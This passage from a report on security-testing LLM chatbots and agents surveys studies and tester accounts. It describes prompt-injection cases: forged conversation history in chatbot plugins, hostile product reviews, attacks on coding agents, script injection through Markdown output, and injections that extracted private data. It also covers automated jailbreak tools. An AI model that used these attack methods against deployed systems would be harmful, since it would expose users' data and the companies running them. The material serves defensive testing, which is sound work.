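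Kaya and colleagues wrote scripts to automate the check for three popular plugins of the 17, which covered about 70% of the sites. They judged that writing a script for every plugin would not scale. Three plugins used WebSockets and the rest used ordinary web requests, some chatbots asked for an email address or consent first, and the same plugin could behave differently across sites.

Eight plugins kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever history the browser sent back. Any visitor to these websites could therefore insert messages that seemed to come from the developer or the chatbot, which Tarnwick's chatbot doesn't allow. This explains the jump from 1% to 73% in the table, and it means a testing tool that only typed into the chat box would have found almost nothing.

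About 8,000 websites used the eight plugins, but had only eight distinct flaws among them. When the maker of the most popular plugin moved the message history to its own servers, this fixed the problem on about half of the sites at once. The maker of the second most popular plugin told the researchers that some customers' workflows rely on changing messages, and added only a warning in its logs.

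Testing for indirect injection was harder, because the researchers would not post hostile reviews on real shops. Of 100 online shops with working chatbots, 36 displayed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about complaints in real reviews, and 13 replied with details that only the reviews contained. An attacker's review could therefore reach the model in at least 13 of the 100 shops, although this doesn't show that the model would follow instructions in it.

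The researchers built a copy of a plugin, planted hostile reviews in it, and tested it with 11 models that have since been superseded. In the safest arrangement, with a strict system prompt and the reviews labelled as tool output, the attack still succeeded in about 5% to 10% of trials. Most of the successes came from two Gemini models. A shop's risk therefore depends on whether the plugin passes a hostile review to the model and how the model responds to it.

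### Agents of one type

Methods designed for one type of agent fall between generic attacks and attacks written for a single application. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) found that generic attacks, which simply tell the agent to follow new instructions, were a poor test of real email agents. The researchers instead based their attacks on how these agents interpret a mailbox, and automated them in a tool that needs no access to the agent's internals. A company could reuse such a tool across several email agents, but the tool would be of little use on a coding agent.

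Coding agents share a different element, the code repository. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that hostile text in code can reach Claude Code, Cursor and Continue, three tools from different makers. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) tested six real coding agents with two attacks aimed at how they call tools, and both attacks outperformed earlier methods. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the GitInject project reproduced eleven attacks in live GitHub workflows (jobs that run automatically when someone changes the code) with AI from four providers.

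That last paper also found that the main use of hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub was by projects instructing their own agents. A coding agent that obeys hidden text may therefore be doing what its owner wants, so a scorer has to check what the agent was told to do and who wrote the instruction.

### The same flaw in two companies' chatbots

*LLM security testing* describes a flaw outside the model. Escape, a company that sells security testing, had its testing agent find the flaw within weeks in customer chatbots at two unrelated companies. Both chatbots wrote their answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. The web page converted the answers for display but did not remove HTML, the code web pages are written in. If an attacker could get the chatbot to write a script, the script would be saved in the transcript and run in the browser of the next person to open the transcript.

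If Tarnwick's chatbot had this flaw, a claims handler who opened the transcript would run the attacker's script while logged in to Tarnwick's systems. A test of the bare model would miss the flaw, because the model only produces text and the damage happens on the page. A connector that sends requests straight to the application and reads the reply would probably miss it too. Escape says that both applications had passed their existing checks, none of which covered how the page displayed answers.

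Escape has a commercial reason to publicise such cases, and two companies are too few to show how common the flaw is. But *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) independently describes a similar case in DeepSeek's chat service. The attacker disguised a script with a simple encoding and had the model decode it, and the page then ran the script. The paper points out that such attacks usually pass through the model to reach a weakness that already exists in conventional software.

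The model still affects how often the attack succeeds. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a small ticket application with a different conventional flaw, which let an attacker direct the server's own web requests. When they ran it with seven models, the attack's success varied substantially. A company that switches to a more resistant model could therefore pass tests it had failed before, even though the flaw remains.

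Testers can avoid this by leaving the model out and giving the page a fixed answer containing a harmless script that contacts their server. They then open the transcript in a browser. If the server receives a message, the page is unsafe, whichever model writes the answers. The same check works for any application with a web page.

### What outsiders can reach and may try

Researchers choose which live applications to study partly by whether they can access them. Liu and colleagues left out products with waiting lists. Kaya and colleagues left out enterprise services such as Zendesk and Intercom, plugins with fewer than 50 installations, and three plugins that had no free or short-term plan. The GPT Store contains only applications that their builders chose to publish. None of these samples includes anything like Tarnwick's document assistant, which requires a staff login and reads confidential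 files. Such applications might be more secure because their owners take more care, or less secure because no outsider has ever attacked them.

Ethical limits also affect which flaws researchers find. Kaya and colleagues identified 144 chatbots that could use tools to do things like book appointments or send notifications, but did not probe them in case a tool took a real action. They relied instead on details the plugin exposed in the page's code and its normal traffic. Prompt leaks dominate the live studies partly because a leaked prompt harms nobody until someone misuses it. Unauthorised payments and deleted records matter more to most companies, but a researcher can't responsibly cause them in someone else's system.

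Auditors can run riskier tests on a copy of an application than on the deployed original, provided the copy resembles it. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), which is about fairness, not security, recommends at least a small manual test of the real chatbot to check that the copy behaves similarly. If the copy lacks the original's filters, the auditor shouldn't use it to judge anything the filters are meant to catch, which would rule out much of a security test.

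In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) set up working agents in a realistic environment that they controlled and attacked them through seven routes, including email, web pages, repositories and group chats. This control meant the attacks could target cryptocurrency transfers or security settings without harming anyone. Injections through group chat succeeded with every model they tested. This approach only works if the tester can install the agent, which nobody outside the supplier can do with a product like Tarnwick's HR assistant.

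When Tarnwick tests systems it built, it has fewer restrictions than these researchers and can compare a leaked prompt with the real one.

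## Reports from testers: effort, cost and blind spots

Hired testers have to work with whatever the client runs, while researchers who study live applications can skip the ones they can't reach. The testers' reports therefore give a better idea of what a general tool saves in practice. But many testers wrote or sell the tool they describe, and few publish timings.

### The first day of a test

In *Getting Started Using LLMs in Application Testing With an MVP*, Walton (2025) had the modest goal of letting testers start attacking a client's LLM on the first day of a job, rather than on the second after six hours of scripting and debugging. Walton, who works for the security consultancy TrustedSec, wrote LLMHaxor, a small extension for the web-testing program Burp Suite, because frameworks such as PyRIT needed an adapter for each client's application. With it, a model on the tester's own computer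 writes each attack in response to the target's last reply. In a demonstration on a public prompting game, the extension made seven reasonable attempts but solved nothing. Walton limited the number of automated requests because the site belonged to someone else.

Eighteen months later, Walton reported in *LLMHaxor Update* (2026) that the same problems remained in a milder form. Tools such as garak now often need only some adjustments to the request format, and a tester can ask a model to write the rest. The tester still has to keep sessions alive, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire. More chat functions had also moved to WebSockets, which the first version of LLMHaxor couldn't handle. Walton added a proxy that collects the pieces of each answer and passes them to Burp as one ordinary web response.

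Some clients insist that all testing be done on a virtual desktop or a machine they supply. Most testing tools have many dependencies, so testers usually install them in a container or virtual machine and copy it for each job. That doesn't work on a client's machine where the tester can't install software or reach the internet, and the client's rules may forbid sending data to an outside model. LLMHaxor runs from the user's home directory with a model small enough for an ordinary processor, but such a small model is a weak attacker. In the TAP experiments described earlier, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 made reusable injections several times as successful, so a test that finds no vulnerabilities using a small model is weaker evidence of security.

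Walton also warns that badly formatted messages can mean "you are not really testing the layer you thought you were." Suppose Tarnwick's chatbot needs a topic code with each message and sends messages without one to a scripted menu. A connector that omits the code would send every attack to the menu, which has no model behind it, and every reply would be fluent and harmless. Asking the chatbot to rephrase a sentence would expose the mistake, but a control question about the claims department's phone number might not, because the menu could include the number.

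### What Microsoft automated and what it left to people

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team between 2021 and October 2024. The team had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT to automate the repetitive work of varying prompts, running known attacks and scoring simple cases such as hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this lets them find flaws faster and cover more risks, but they don't report the hours saved or the share of flaws that automation found.

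One of the testers' examples shows what automation missed. They used prompt injections in less widely used languages to discover the names of an application's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand. A general tool could have translated the first prompts, but a person had to recognise that the function names were useful.

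Another product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so a malicious video file could make the server send requests to internal systems regardless of what the model did. In a third case, a vision model usually refused harmful requests typed as text. It often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared in an image, a weakness that testers using a text-only connector would have missed.

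Knowing the product also saves work. For example, a small model that can't read Base64 doesn't need testing with Base64 attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the harm an application could cause and work back to the attacks that might cause it. They also found models unreliable at judging replies in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and brought in experts to assess those replies.

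Even a simple test needs someone to read the results. A tester at NVISO ran promptfoo's access-control tests on a lab chatbot that relied on the model to enforce each user's permissions. The tool reported a pass rate of 93.33%, but its grader had missed a successful attack, and the corrected rate was 86.66%. These percentages fit 15 tests with two successful attacks. An iterative attack apparently raised the number of successes to four, but the difference is too small to rule out chance. Whatever the test score, a developer reading the chatbot's code would see at once that nothing in it checked permissions.

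### Seventeen applications in Singapore

In early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's digital regulator, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications tested included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a coding assistant. Most organisations worried more about inaccurate answers than about attackers, so the pilot is better evidence about the effort of testing applications in general than about security testing.

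According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), many of the tests took the two teams a total of 50–100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds. At that rate, 40 applications would need 2,000–4,000 hours. Participants spent so much time deciding what to test, and how, that they had little left for running tests, though the report doesn't break down the hours by task. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". Most firms used only a few hundred test cases.

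The difficulties that participants reported point the same way:

| Difficulty | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| API access, throughput or speed | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security constraints | 5 |
| Too little visibility inside the application | 4 |
| Access to subject experts | 4 |
| Repeatability of results | 3 |

Most testers had trouble getting suitable test data, and some had trouble connecting to the applications. The organisations had agreed to let outsiders test their applications, so connecting was probably easier than it would be with a supplier like the one behind Tarnwick's HR assistant. Ten testing firms used their own platforms. These were difficult to install inside the client's network in the time available, so the firms generally needed an external API or exported data.

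Testers used ready-made benchmarks for five applications, mainly to test for general risks such as toxic content, data disclosure and insecure code. The benchmarks didn't help with questions that depended on an organisation's own documents. The testing firm Advai refined its attacks on Checkmate, a scam-checking service, using its knowledge of how the agent passed work from one step to the next.

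The AI Verify Foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot can't show whether tailored tests found more flaws than general ones. The programme has continued, and its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) gives a total of 30 applications.

### From weeks to hours

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, claim a much larger saving, from "weeks to hours". They describe an agent that takes instructions in plain English, chooses among more than 45 attack methods, writes a Python program to run them and sorts the results by severity. All three work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform.

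The "hours" come from a single run in which the agent attacked Llama Scout, a 2025 Meta model, with 68 harmful goals and three methods: TAP, Crescendo and GAP, a relative of TAP. It made 7,727 attempts in about three hours, without anyone writing code. Nobody measured the "weeks" by doing the same job with PyRIT or garak. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's, and they expect a comprehensive assessment to take days.

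The target was a bare model on a hosting service, so the agent did not have to log in to an application, maintain sessions, plant a document or find out which tools another agent had called. The run shows that an agent can assemble a jailbreak test quickly, but not how long it would take to assemble tests for Tarnwick's four systems.

The reported attack success rate of 85% also appears to count some refusals as successes. Of 674 attacks, 401 produced a full jailbreak, 20 partial compliance and 253 a refusal, so the rate for full jailbreaks is 59.5%. The 85% matches the 573 "findings", which include every result with a severity score of at least 0.3. Of these, 421 were of medium severity or higher, which equals the number of full and partial successes, so the other 152 were apparently attacks that the platform itself had classified as refusals. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and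 judged the replies.

Dheekonda and colleagues cite stronger evidence for automation in general. In an earlier study that Pearce and Landers co-wrote, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled, and the comparison doesn't measure working hours.

### How much AI-written connectors solve

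Current models can write most connectors in minutes if a tester supplies a captured request and a few sample replies. That removes much of the coding that Walton complained about in 2025. The client still has to create test accounts, allow network access and give permission. Someone also has to check the code for the silent failures described earlier.

AI can also help fit attacks to a target. Tarnwick could give a coding agent the source code of its document assistant, ask it to find every place where outside text can reach the model, and have it write injections for each one. But the agent can't tell from the code whether a claims handler should see a particular contract, unless someone has written the rule down.

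Detection checks are hard to reuse because applications give their tools different names, but a model could write a separate check for each application's log. It can't create a log that the supplier of the HR assistant refuses to share. So AI-written code can reduce all three parts of the compatibility problem for software the company controls, but mainly the first part for a product the company can only use from outside.

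Results could become even harder to compare. If an agent writes a new connector, new attacks and a new scorer for each of 40 applications, every application gets a test that runs, but the 40 success rates no longer measure the same thing. To compare applications, a company would still need a fixed set of attacks and a common definition of success alongside the tailored tests.

### What 800,000 calls cost

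Suppose a company has 40 systems and a suite of 4,000 prompts, and sends each prompt five times because replies vary. The number of calls is

4,000 × 5 × 40 = 800,000.

Each system receives 20,000 calls, which take about five and a half hours at 60 calls a minute. If each system has its own rate limit, the company can test all 40 overnight. If they all share one provider account with that limit, the scan takes 222 hours, or more than nine days, and uses some of the allowance that customers' calls also draw on. A coding agent that needs two minutes per task would take almost 28 days to do 20,000 tasks one at a time, whatever the rate limit.

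If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of replies, the scan produces about 8,000 false alarms, which someone would need 133 hours to read at a minute each. Using a model as the judge adds another 800,000 calls.

Multi-turn and other adaptive attacks multiply these numbers. In Dreadnode's run, Crescendo needed an average of 9.4 attempts per goal and TAP 25.4. If each attempt is one call to the target, and the company uses all 4,000 prompts as goals with five repeats, the totals are:

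| Method | Calls per system | Time per system at 60 calls a minute | Calls for 40 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 20,000 | 5.6 hours | 0.8 million |
| Crescendo | 188,000 | 52 hours | 7.5 million |
| TAP | 508,000 | 141 hours | 20.3 million |

These estimates are probably too low for a well-defended application, because attacks on Llama Scout succeeded easily and a resistant target would use up more of the permitted attempts. The attacker and judge models roughly triple the number of model calls. Each turn must also wait for the previous reply, so a tester can save time only by running several conversations at once.

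The company can avoid most of these calls by choosing fewer goals, because many of the 4,000 prompts will be variations on the same request. With 200 distinct goals and five repeats, TAP needs 25,400 calls per system, or about seven hours.

Finding rare failures by sending many prompts is also expensive. Catching a failure with a 0.01% rate, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 independent prompts. In a guest article in the Singapore report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimates about 10,000, but that many give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). For a failure that rare, it makes more sense to look for the conditions that cause it.

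### Live data and suspended accounts

A test attack that succeeds against a live agent does real harm. If 1% of 20,000 injections get an agent to send an email, it sends 200 emails, perhaps to customers. NVISO's lab avoided this by giving the chatbot tools that returned invented data and sent nothing. In the Singapore pilot, at least two testers worked in a staging environment, a copy of the application separate from the live one.

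Tarnwick could do the same for its three systems, with invented customers and a mail server that records messages without delivering them. The copy has to return to its starting state after each attack, because a planted document or altered record could affect the next result. For the HR assistant, the team should ask the supplier for a separate test account with no real employees in it. If the supplier refuses, the team can still try attacks that do no harm if they succeed, such as getting the assistant to print a marker.

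Even if every attack fails, twenty thousand hostile conversations could distort customer-service statistics, trigger security alerts or end up in data that the company later uses to improve the chatbot. Using a labelled test account makes these conversations easy to remove.

A provider that monitors for misuse may see only that Tarnwick's account has started sending requests for malware. If the provider suspends the account, both the test and the customer chatbot could stop working. It is unclear how often this happens, but testers can easily guard against it by getting the provider's permission and using a separate account with the same model settings and filters as the live one. Spreading the scan over several nights also leaves more capacity for customers, provided the connector renews its login.

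### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the company with 40 applications has 1,000 working hours a year for security testing. A tailored test takes 75 hours, the middle of the range in the Singapore pilot, and a shared baseline takes ten hours per application, including setup and reading the flagged replies.

| Plan | Shared baseline | Tailored tests | Applications with no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored tests only | None | 13 applications | 27 |
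| Equal shares | 25 hours on each of 40 | None | 0 |
| Split | 10 hours on each of 40 | 8 applications | 0 |

The split is usually the best of the three. It gives every application a basic test that the company can repeat when a model changes, and leaves 600 hours for the eight applications where a failure would do the most damage. Equal shares give even the riskiest application only a third of the time a tailored test needs.

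The baseline should cover risks that nearly every application shares. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists four in Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. For security, the company could add a planted secret and an invented outside address where it can observe the results. For comparisons over time, the company should use the scores from this common set.

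The company can divide its calls similarly. A baseline of 500 well-chosen prompts, sent five times to all 40 systems, uses 100,000 of the 800,000 calls. Splitting the remaining 700,000 evenly among the eight riskiest applications gives each 87,500 calls, enough to run TAP five times on each of nearly 700 goals at Dreadnode's average number of calls.

The company can choose the eight by following Microsoft's approach and starting with the harm each application could cause. An agent that pays invoices and reads outside email should come before an assistant that searches public brochures, even if the assistant did worse on the baseline. Even a high-ranking bought-in product may be a poor use of 75 hours if the tester can't see what it does. For Tarnwick's HR assistant, the company might learn more by making test access and tool logs a condition of renewing the contract.

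The ranking also has to change as the applications change. At eight tailored tests a year, the company would need five years to cover all 40 applications, and a harmless assistant may gain access to payment data in the meantime. New tools, new permissions or a surprising baseline result are good reasons to move an application up the list.

### Upkeep

Connectors need repair when applications change. If each of the 40 breaks twice a year and takes three hours to fix and recheck, the company spends 240 hours on repairs, almost a quarter of its budget. AI-written fixes should reduce the repair time, but someone still has to notice that a connector has broken.

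The tools also change. Agent Security Index's directory *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) shows new releases of promptfoo and garak in October 2026, but no change to promptmap's code since December 2025. Updates may alter a tool's attacks or scorers, and an unmaintained tool may stop working with newer applications. Before updating, testers can run the old and new versions on the same target to see how much of any score change comes from the tool.

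A vendor can also discontinue a whole testing product. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) told Evals users that it was winding the service down and recommended promptfoo instead. Users who follow its migration guide must recreate each evaluation by hand. OpenAI warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems and advises users to validate any recreated grader before relying on it. The move is easier for a company that has kept its attacks, replies and human labels in ordinary files.

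### Who owns the tools

OpenAI recommended promptfoo three months after agreeing to buy it. In its March announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it would build promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents, and continue the open-source project. The purchase had not yet closed, but by November Agent Security Index listed promptfoo as part of OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models".

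OpenAI therefore owns a tool that companies use to compare its models with those of its competitors. Promptfoo's default judge is also an OpenAI model, which could skew the comparison if models are lenient towards replies that resemble their own. In the Singapore report, Leigh Bates of PwC lists this kind of bias as a risk but says PwC had not observed it in its own assessments. There is no evidence here that promptfoo favours OpenAI. Its code is open, so outsiders can inspect its attacks and grading instructions, but they can't inspect the hosted judge in the same way.

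Using garak or PyRIT instead of promptfoo would not avoid the problem, since garak comes from NVIDIA and PyRIT from Microsoft, and both companies sell AI products. A model maker may prefer a test that finds few problems in its own products. Security companies have a different interest. CrowdStrike, for example, sells software that protects agents while they run, so it may gain when a test finds many problems. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company agreed in November to buy Dreadnode, a deal that still had to close.

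Independent testers can help, and Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for them in May 2026. A company can also do its own check of a tool by having people label a sample of replies, then scoring the same sample with the default judge and with a judge from another developer. If the default judge misses more successful attacks on its own developer's models than on other models, the company should change the judge before comparing suppliers.
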